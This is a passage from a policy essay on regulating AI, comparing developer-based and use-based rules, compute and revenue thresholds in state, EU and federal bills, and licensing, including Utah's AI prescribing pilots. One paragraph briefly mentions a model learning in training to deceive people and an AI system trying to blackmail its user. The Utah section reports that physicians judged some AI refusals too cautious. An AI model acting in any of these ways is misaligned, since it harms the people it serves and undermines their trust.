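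They compare this with the difference between banks and medicines. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on constant monitoring by the company that runs it.

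Another reason is that firms change more slowly than models. Within a few months, OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched its full-size o1 in mathematics and programming. Developers also produce systems by adjusting and combining existing models, so it is hard to say when a model is new. If a law required a safety report for every new model, a developer and a regulator could argue over whether an update counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the developer report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and report separately before major decisions.

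They also want the law to help the public learn what the risks are. If the law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties, whereas covering developers regardless of what they find would remove that reason.

Finally, there are few firms to watch. This is probably the strongest practical argument for an actor-based rule, and it fits Shavell's point about administrative costs. The claim that the group of frontier firms changes slowly is less secure over a long period, because firms can enter or leave it, but a regulator can still follow a few firms more easily than hundreds of models.

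Ball and Ramakrishnan know that none of this deals with Person D. They concede that in a world where models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, rules on large developers may not be enough and they have no very good answer for the rest.

If the dangerous models came from a manageable number of smaller firms, lawmakers could write another actor-based rule for those firms, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable for long. They think strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between governments. They are more confident about heavy public investment in making essential infrastructure harder to attack, which would probably involve using frontier models for defence.

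The concession matters more now than when they made it in July 2025. The situation they feared has partly arrived for break-ins, since beginners have already used AI against ordinary companies. The evidence is still much weaker for biological weapons, the example they gave.

### The argument for regulating uses

Writers on AI call an activity-based rule "use-based" when the activity is a use of AI. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, advocates argue that such rules protect innovation by letting developers experiment without having to obtain licences or meet many technical standards.

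This argument is strongest for skills that have both good and bad uses. A model that finds software flaws can help a company repair them or help a thief exploit them. Making the developer remove the skill takes it away from both, but a ban on break-ins restricts only the thief. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, similarly hold that interventions become blunter as they move upstream, away from users and toward models and chips. They warn that limits on offensive capabilities may also weaken beneficial ones.

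A use-based rule also covers Person D and Firm C from the start. Legislators do not have to guess which firms will matter in five years, or update the law when a small company gains a capability that once belonged to a large one. They can also begin with harms that people already understand. Nearly all US states have prohibited sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Such a ban makes sense whether the creator used a commercial service or a model on a home computer.

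A rule that regulates an activity can still be too broad, so legislators have to describe the act precisely. Federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws' broad wording could discourage parody and satire, which the US Constitution protects.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules on developers, because they cover so many more people. Their main example is the Texas bill HB 1709, which would have required paperwork from many businesses that merely used AI. This is a good objection to rules like HB 1709, but a much weaker one to a ban on a specific harmful act, which requires no paperwork from people who do not commit it.

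A better objection to regulating how people use AI is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users generally cannot detect or correct this, and they may be the victims. A rule about how customers use AI does not protect a customer whose AI system tries to blackmail them. Lawmakers would also have to predict the important uses of a technology whose abilities keep changing.

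The two sides are therefore partly talking about different harms. Use-based rules are better suited to a person who misuses a model that works as intended, while duties on developers are better suited to an unsafe model or company. The two sides do disagree about misuse that developers could make harder, such as hacking with a commercial model. For such misuse, the drafter has to weigh the attacks that a developer's safeguards would prevent against the legitimate work they would obstruct.

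### Whoever can best prevent the harm

Another principle for misuse of this kind is to place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Shavell traces the idea to early work on accident law by Guido Calabresi and others, who called this party the "least-cost avoider". Curl and Rozenshtein apply the principle to AI, arguing that a policy is likely to work better the more precisely its makers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. They list seven kinds of actor to consider, including chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and end users.

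Suppose the supplier of Person D's model could spend $5,000 to restrict what the agent can access, and this would reduce the risk as much as the $40,000 of precautions. Society would save $35,000 by having the supplier do it. The supplier is also more likely to have assets to lose and an address where a regulator can find it. The authorities could then avoid the difficulty with Person D by supervising one company instead of its millions of customers.

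However, the supplier must have real control. Shavell gives the example of a homeowner who orders a delivery. Making the homeowner liable for the truck's accidents would add legal costs but hardly improve safety, because the homeowner has little influence over the driver. A company that rents out computers without seeing what its customers run may have similarly little influence over them. If Person D uses a downloaded model on a home computer, there may be no supplier left to take the precaution.

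Another problem with assigning the duty to the least-cost avoider is that preventing the harm often takes two parties. A supplier can block obvious attacks, but when a user asks for help testing a company's defences, only the user knows whether the company has given permission. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act divides responsibility in roughly this way for intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. It applies to individuals who share the images and requires platforms to remove them after a complaint.

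### Questions for the drafter

A drafter can put these tests to work by answering the following questions separately for each harm.

1. **Could the harm happen even if every large developer were well run?** If so, duties on developers cannot be the whole law, and it needs a rule about the act.
2. **Can the law describe the harmful act precisely and on its own?** If the danger lies in a combination of models, staff and security, the duty should fall on the firm.
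3. **Could the people who might cause the harm pay for it?** If not, the law needs something besides damages. The answer depends on the size of the harm as well as the size of the firm.
4. **Would anyone find them?** A higher penalty can make up for a low chance of detection only if the offender is able to bear it.
5. **Who knows which precautions work?** If only the developer does, the law should start by making it disclose what it knows, because detailed instructions from officials are likely to be wrong.
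6. **How many people would the authorities have to check?** Inspection suits ten laboratories, but for ten million users the law will have to rely mostly on bans and on other people's precautions.
7. **Who could prevent the harm most cheaply, and does the person causing it still depend on them?** If a supplier has real control, it should share the duty for as long as that dependence lasts.

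## Drawing the line around a class of AI firms

When the danger lies in how a developer runs its business, the law has to define which developers it covers. California, New York and Illinois all use the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in annual revenue. Under the revenue test, Lab B, which has a powerful model but no sales, has only the lighter duties. In 2026 members of Congress tried to deal with such laboratories by counting spending as well as revenue, but only partly succeeded. Meanwhile, training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

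### Two numbers in three state laws

New York and Illinois, like SB 53, use revenue only to decide which frontier developers count as large (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). The revenue of affiliates (companies under common control) is included, so Lab A cannot avoid being classed as large by moving its research into a subsidiary that has no customers.

The laws address catastrophic risk, which in California means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The table follows *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's bill shortly before it became law.

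| Duty in California | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a report with each new model** | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| **Report critical safety incidents** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| **Make no misleading statements** | About catastrophic risk | Also about whether it follows its own safety framework |
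| **Protect employees who report dangers** | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| **Publish and follow a safety framework** | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| **Tell the state about risks from internal use** | No | Yes, normally every three months |

New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for an ordinary incident report instead of 15 days. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

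Revenue also affects the penalties a developer faces for breaking the rules. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These apply to large frontier developers, as do SB 53's civil penalties. Both states require Lab B to report critical safety incidents, but it faces no such fine for failing to do so.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That test would have covered Lab B. The amended act follows California's pattern instead, which is simpler for companies that operate in both states, but the spending test was better for covering a laboratory without customers.

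Late amendments also raised California's own revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes to opposition concerns. The change exempted a developer with $300 million in sales from publishing a safety framework, although nothing about its models had changed. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a firm can afford paperwork but a poor measure of whether its model is dangerous.

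### Europe's lower line and the objection about start-ups

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets a compute threshold ten times lower and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test and secure the model, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

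The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and number of users. The threshold is therefore only a starting point in Europe, whereas in the American state laws it is decisive. Lab B would have all the European duties as soon as it put its model on the EU market.

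In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a line at 10^25 operations would cover start-ups. The arithmetic partly supports his objection. If a chip performs a quadrillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, while 10^26 would cost $56 million. Real runs cost two or three times as much because chips sit idle much of the time until data arrives, but a well-funded start-up could still pay for the smaller run. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025.

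But being above a line matters only because of the duties it triggers. If a firm must only publish a few pages about each model and report emergencies, a start-up that has just spent $15 million on training can manage it. Lawmakers can also reserve costly duties, such as annual audits, for firms that pass a second test. SB 1047, California's earlier attempt at a frontier AI law, did this with a cost test. A defence of the bill in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that it affected only models costing more than $100 million in computing power to train. Sacks's objection is therefore a good argument against combining a low compute line with heavy duties, but a weak one against low lines in general.

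People who want a lower line are also right that a start-up's model can be as dangerous as anyone else's. Exempting the firm because it is small does not reduce that danger, and the objection does not address this.

### Federal bills and the laboratory without revenue

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It used the familiar compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but a developer also needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one.

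Lab B would have had no duties under this draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would also have imposed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If that clause had displaced SB 53, Lab B would have lost even the light duties it has in California.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan, with four colleagues, introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It removed the revenue floor from the lowest tier and added an AI spending test to the higher tiers. Firms in each higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists these duties.

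- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model, including its risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. They must publish and follow a safety framework, pass through an independent audit every year and register with a new official in the Commerce Department.
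- **Very large frontier developers** had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. They must also keep a licensed outside organisation that continually assesses whether their precautions are adequate.

A developer must meet both money tests in the July text, so Lab B would stay in the bottom tier whether it spent $3 billion or $30 billion. The FRONTIER Act brought Lab B back under the law, but its spending alone was not enough to trigger the heavier duties.

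The revenue test seems to add little here. A firm that has spent $1 billion on AI development can pay for an auditor, so the usual argument for sparing small businesses does not apply. If spending were the only test, Lab B would count as a large frontier developer. Replacing "both" with "either" would also cover Lab B, but it would cover every frontier developer with modest sales too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger of $1 billion a year in AI research spending avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on revenue. It doesn't depend on training compute either, so it would cover a laboratory that spent the money on many small runs. It also includes firms that plan to spend that much in the current year, so it can apply before a large training run has begun.

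The next table compares how the tests apply to four developers that all train models using more than 10^26 operations. Lab A is assumed to have spent $15 billion on AI development over three years. The start-up has $20 million in annual revenue and has spent $2 billion over three years. The software company has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $600 million over three years. Both the start-up and the software company spent the same amount each year.

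| Developer | Three state laws | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | More than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab A** | Large | Large | Very large | Covered |
| **Lab B** | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer | Covered |
| **Start-up** | Frontier developer | Not covered | Large | Not covered |
| **Software company** | Large | Large | Frontier developer | Not covered |

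The state laws and the FRONTIER Act rank the start-up and the software company differently. The state laws give more duties to the company with more customers, while the FRONTIER Act gives more to the other, which spends more on AI. If the concern is catastrophic risk from frontier development, the FRONTIER Act's ranking makes more sense.

The period over which a law counts money also affects when a firm changes class. California looks at the previous calendar year, so a laboratory with no revenue in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act would check the past 36 months on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing firm would move up much sooner, but a firm would also take longer to move down after one expensive year.

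Spending tests need a definition that accountants cannot easily work around. The July text counts money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether the firm expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years. But because security and evaluation count, a developer just under the $1 billion threshold could stay there by spending less on safety.

The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By early December Trahan had put forward a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and two other bills had been proposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The July text would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so the states'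 two numbers would still matter even if Congress passed one of them.

The two newer bills impose duties at different stages. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. If a laboratory like Lab B used a powerful model privately for years, a duty that begins at release would not affect it during that time, however low the threshold.

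Both bills also make the consequences of drawing the line badly more serious. A firm wrongly covered by SB 53 has to publish some documents, but one wrongly covered by a law like the MONITOR Act may have to hold back a product while it waits for approval.

### Compute as a weaker guide to capability

Lawmakers chose training compute because bigger training runs had fairly predictably produced better models. Governor Gavin Newsom questioned that choice in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Its requirements included that developers take precautions before training began and be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom argued in his veto message that a law about only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models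 might be equally dangerous.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold but imposed much lighter duties. The criticism still applies, and changes in how companies build models have strengthened it.

DeepSeek's R1 is a good example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named it as one of four modern frontier models in its analysis of SB 53. Yet R1 falls well outside the bill's definition. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figures for a rough calculation. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

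6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek trained its original model with about one thirtieth of the computing power that marks the California line and one third of the European one. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This made R1 much better at mathematics and programming and took a small fraction of the original computing power. The American laws do count reinforcement learning toward the total, but that does little good if a small amount produces a large gain.

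Models can also improve without further training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when it has more time for them. OpenAI reported this pattern when it introduced its o1 model in September 2024. This computation happens while someone is using the model, so it does not count as training compute. The same model can therefore be more dangerous when its user can afford to run it for longer.

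Developers can also avoid a large training run through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, prepared with the help of R1, to improve much smaller models. The small model gains some of the larger one's skill, but the operations used to train the larger model do not obviously count toward the small model's total.

Ordinary research makes training more efficient as well. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in a little over two years. A model that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 could be matched with 10^25 by about the end of 2027. The estimate's range of 5 to 14 months per halving puts that date between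 early 2027 and the summer of 2029.

Falling chip prices cause the opposite error. More firms will be able to afford 10^26 operations, including firms whose models are no longer near the frontier. Over time, a fixed compute line therefore covers more harmless models and also misses a growing number of capable ones. SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have limited the first problem by excluding cheap runs, but it would have made the second worse. The July FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute line but not lower it, so they could correct only the first problem.

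Compute remains useful because developers can estimate it in advance and the largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using it as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then using other evidence to decide what precautions those models need. The European presumption works roughly this way. SB 53 comes close for a different reason, since crossing the compute threshold alone brings only light duties.

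### Staying just below the line

A threshold can also change the behaviour of firms near it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow stricter procedures for mass dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016), which covers French firms from 1995 to 2007, found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50.

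The firms in the cluster were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that many could have grown and chose not to. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their main model, the economy lost 3.4 percent of GDP, mostly because French wages adjust slowly, but with fully flexible wages the loss would have been 1.3 percent. The estimated loss therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the labour market, but the cluster is visible in the raw counts of firms.

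AI developers have a similar incentive, as do banks near an asset threshold. Suppose the duties of a large frontier developer cost $5 million a year, and a firm keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. The firm would gain by turning away up to $25 million in sales to stay at the $500 million threshold. Only firms that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $525 million would have a reason to do this. Thousands of French firms had close to 50 employees, but only five to ten American developers are at the frontier, and there may be none in that revenue range.

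Stopping short of the compute line is easier, especially for developers whose planned runs would barely cross it. A developer that had planned a run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations could stop at 0.99 × 10^26, using only about 3 percent less computing power, with hardly any effect on the model. A laboratory that needs 5 × 10^26 operations to compete would have to give up four fifths of its run, so it will accept the duties instead.

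### Splitting a firm or a training run

A firm can also try to get below a threshold by splitting into smaller companies. Laws usually address this by counting affiliates together. Under SB 53, two sister companies with revenue of $300 million each are treated as having $600 million combined, so if either is a frontier developer, it counts as a large one.

SB 53 includes companies that control each other directly or through intermediaries, but all three parts of the definition of "affiliate" in the FRONTIER Act's July text refer to control through an intermediary. Read literally, that leaves out the simplest case, in which a parent company owns a subsidiary directly. A court might well decide that Congress cannot have meant this, but adding one word to the bill would avoid a lawsuit over the question.

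Counting affiliates does less to stop a firm from dividing a training run. SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but has no such rule for their computing power. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but neither company's share is. On a literal reading, the result is a frontier model without a frontier developer, even if the two companies have the same owner.

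Courts can sometimes disregard corporate structures set up to avoid a law. The US Supreme Court held in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) that a taxpayer could not get a tax advantage from a company she had set up only to pass shares through and then dissolve. Tax lawyers call this principle substance over form. Under the related step transaction doctrine, a court can treat a series of prearranged steps as a single transaction. In employment law, courts sometimes count the staff of several companies together if they share owners, managers and operations, so that an employer cannot avoid a law by dividing its workforce on paper.

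These doctrines are of limited use for AI law. Courts apply them after the fact and may hesitate to extend a tax or employment doctrine to a statute with its own precise definitions. "Piercing the corporate veil" is even less useful, because it only makes owners liable for a company's debts, and courts seldom allow it without serious abuse of the company form.

A legislature can avoid the uncertainty by writing the principle into the statute. Under American merger rules, companies must notify the government of deals above a certain size, and officials must disregard any device the parties use to avoid notification. Banking law goes further and makes it a crime to split up cash deposits to avoid the report a bank must file on deposits above $10,000. An AI statute could similarly add together the computing power of companies that divide a training run to stay below the threshold.

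That still leaves a genuine sale, in which the second company buys a half-trained model from an unrelated company and neither is trying to evade the law. A law could cover the buyer by counting only the total computing power used to train the model, but then Firm C, which makes small changes to someone else's large model, would become a frontier developer too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a compromise. A company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original model's training. The buyer in the example would qualify because it added 5 × 10^25 operations to a model that had taken 6 × 10^25, but Firm C's changes would be too small.

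## Reserving an activity for licence holders

A licensing law bans everyone except licence holders from an activity, such as prescribing drugs or representing someone in court. An authority approves people or firms one by one, whereas a revenue or compute threshold covers a firm automatically once it grows large enough. Licensing therefore regulates by both activity and actor, because the ban applies to an activity, while the permission and the professional duties that come with it apply to a class of actors.

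Doctors have to complete training and pass examinations before they can practise alone. A board then sets standards of conduct, hears complaints, and can suspend or revoke a licence without a criminal trial. A licence also makes its holder less judgment-proof, because losing it hurts even a doctor with few assets. A doctor with $100,000 in savings and a licence that will bring in another $2 million over a career has $2.1 million to lose.

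Reserving an activity for licence holders excludes everyone else, however competent they are. Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, estimates that about a fifth of US jobs require formal certification, and calls licences the strongest legal exclusion of machines because a machine cannot qualify for one. Licences also restrict people who use new tools. North Carolina reserves surveying for licensed surveyors, and a federal court upheld the state's restriction on unlicensed drone operators whose maps and models counted as surveying.

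### Helping oneself, helping others and selling help

Person D can now get help with a lawsuit or a rash from an ordinary chatbot. Whether that is lawful depends largely on whether the problem is Person D's own or someone else's.

| Use of AI | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| **Person D deals with their own problem** | Lawful, since people may represent themselves | Lawful, but prescription drugs still require a licensed prescriber |
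| **Person D handles a neighbour's problem** | Usually unauthorised practice | Usually unauthorised practice if Person D diagnoses or treats |
| **A company offers the tool to the public** | Unsettled | Unsettled for advice; prescribing needs a waiver like Utah's |

Medical licensing still partly constrains people who treat themselves, because a pharmacist will not dispense a prescription drug on a chatbot's advice. People who represent themselves in court face no such barrier. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that two recent studies found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of these people's filings, and that the share has risen every year since ChatGPT came out.

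Licensing rules that let people help themselves but not others can produce odd results. Upsolve, a legal technology organisation, wanted trained non-lawyers to give free advice to people whose creditors had sued them. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed its free-speech challenge to New York's licensing rules, finding that the state had a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent representation (Bloomberg Government, *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit*, 2026). A debtor in New York may therefore rely on a chatbot alone, but a trained volunteer may not give the same advice for free.

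### Disputes over AI tools

In the leading case on companies, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her a year later that she could not reopen it. According to the complaint, she then asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had misled her, fired him when it answered yes, and used it to write her court papers.

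After the court refused to reopen the case, she filed a second lawsuit, with 44 motions and other requests. One of her filings cited a case that does not exist, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. Nippon wants $10.3 million in damages and an order stopping OpenAI from providing legal assistance in Illinois.

The case was still pending in October. Kalish points out that Illinois has two relevant statutes, one from the 1800s on unlicensed individuals and one from 1917 that bans corporations from selling legal services. Nippon relied on the first, though the second seems to fit better. A judge could therefore reject the claim without deciding whether a company may offer this kind of help.

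OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and that it cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to aid an abuse of the courts. These positions are compatible, although Kalish sees a contradiction, because a book of legal forms can also help its reader without intending anything. The comparison is weaker on the licensing claim, because ChatGPT allegedly wrote arguments for one woman's dispute, while a book gives every reader the same text.

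If Nippon got its order, people in Illinois would keep their right to represent themselves but lose the help that makes it useful to many of them. Texas faced a similar choice in 1999, when a federal court held that a program for writing wills and contracts amounted to unauthorised practice. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted such software, as long as it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

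A narrower rule would forbid companies to pretend that a product has a licence. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI over chatbots that presented themselves as psychiatrists (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). New York legislators have considered a bill that would let users sue over chatbots posing as licensed professionals (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*). In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop making claims it could not support. Courts and regulators can decide cases like these without drawing a line between general information and professional practice.

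In England, a company can obtain a licence to provide legal services. The Solicitors Regulation Authority approved a law firm built around AI in 2025, and the firm has since won a court case, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). Because the firm holds the licence, the regulator can discipline the firm.

### Utah's pilots

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive state rules for a single company if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Each agreement covers one product and a defined set of tasks for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Utah cannot waive federal law, which also does not allow AI to prescribe, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it will not intervene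 (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

The first medical pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system then checks a prescription database, asks about side effects and other medicines, and recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

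In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI also issues first prescriptions, for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the system can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. It must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

Both pilots reduce human review in stages. The table combines information from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

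| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| **Review beforehand** | A physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| **Review afterwards** | Physicians check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | A physician checks every case at least weekly, up to 500 patients |
| **Sampling** | Physicians check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | A physician checks 10 percent each month, and every case with a side effect or referral |

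Nolla can move to the next stage only if its system agrees with physicians at least 95 percent of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to 0.6 percent, or about one patient in 167. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, for which a mistake can be fatal. And 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would provide little evidence about any one drug. The state later changed the rule so that each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance.

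Sampling has a similar weakness. If Nolla's system issued five faulty prescriptions in a month, a 10 percent sample would have about a 41 percent chance of including at least one. This makes the separate review of every reported side effect important.

Doctronic's early results are fairly encouraging. In the first five months, its system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After second opinions, at least one physician had agreed with 97 percent, so the system recommended a renewal that neither physician supported in about 2 percent of all requests. Physicians also thought 31 percent of its refusals were too cautious. But the sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an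 independent review.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointing out that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. They have since set up a working group with the board.

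### A licence for a person, a firm or a system

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that it does not license AI companies to practise a profession. It says that every prescription is issued under a physician's name and licence, and that the licensing standards for these physicians have not changed.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's agreement. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the system's renewals, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient. It would be unfair to punish physicians for decisions they never saw. But once they stop checking renewals in advance, being named on a prescription no longer puts their licence at risk as it normally would.

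The firm now has most of the duties that a licence normally brings. Doctronic had to submit a safety plan for approval, it reports to the state every month, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Companies in the prescribing pilots must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or show that they can insure themselves, which reduces the judgment-proof problem. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's agreement with Nolla, forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm.

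However, the permission is also tied to a system. A doctor can take a licence to a new employer and treat many kinds of illness, whereas Doctronic may use its system only for the listed drugs and cannot transfer the permission without the state's consent. Utah has in effect created a temporary licence for one firm to use one system for one task, though officials avoid calling it that. Firm C could apply for such an agreement if it could afford the physicians and the insurance, but Person D realistically could not.

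### Protecting the public or the profession

The main argument for licensing is that patients and clients often cannot judge the quality of a service, even afterwards. A patient who recovers may not know whether the treatment helped, and a bad contract may cause no trouble for ten years. Damages come too late for someone who has died or lost a home. An entry test keeps out some incompetent providers before they can hurt anyone.

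There is evidence that this can work. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times in the early twentieth century, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. Many midwives at the time had little formal training, so even a basic requirement could make a difference.

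The case against licensing is that members of a profession often help decide who may compete with them. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth after dentists complained about these competitors' low prices. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board could not claim a state's immunity from competition law, because no state official actively supervised it. Utah's medical board has a similar conflict of interest over cheap AI prescriptions, but its safety concerns may still be valid.

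Stricter rules in modern markets often raise prices without a visible gain in quality. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) studied state limits on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor. Stricter limits raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 percent, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Those measures could miss smaller differences in care, but the result bears directly on Utah, where the question is again whether routine prescribing needs a physician.

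*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that stricter licensing for home repairs was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers. This is weaker evidence about medicine and law, because a customer can see whether a plumber fixed a tap but not whether a doctor chose the right drug.

Together, these studies suggest that a licence helps most when unlicensed providers are poorly trained and their mistakes are serious and hard to see. AI may resemble a poorly trained provider less and less often, but its mistakes may still be serious and hard to see. That favours testing AI systems on particular tasks, as Utah does, over banning them or exempting them altogether.

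### Licensing when expert help is cheap

A licensing law can still control acts that someone else has to check before they go ahead. Pharmacists can refuse a prescription that doesn't come from an authorised prescriber, and courts can refuse to let Person D speak for a neighbour. Neither needs to know whether AI produced the advice.

Controlling the advice itself is much harder. If Person D quietly uses a chatbot to write a neighbour's letters, a licensing board is unlikely to find out. A ban on companies would reach the large commercial services, but not someone who runs an open-weight model at home. A broad ban could therefore push people towards services that no regulator supervises.

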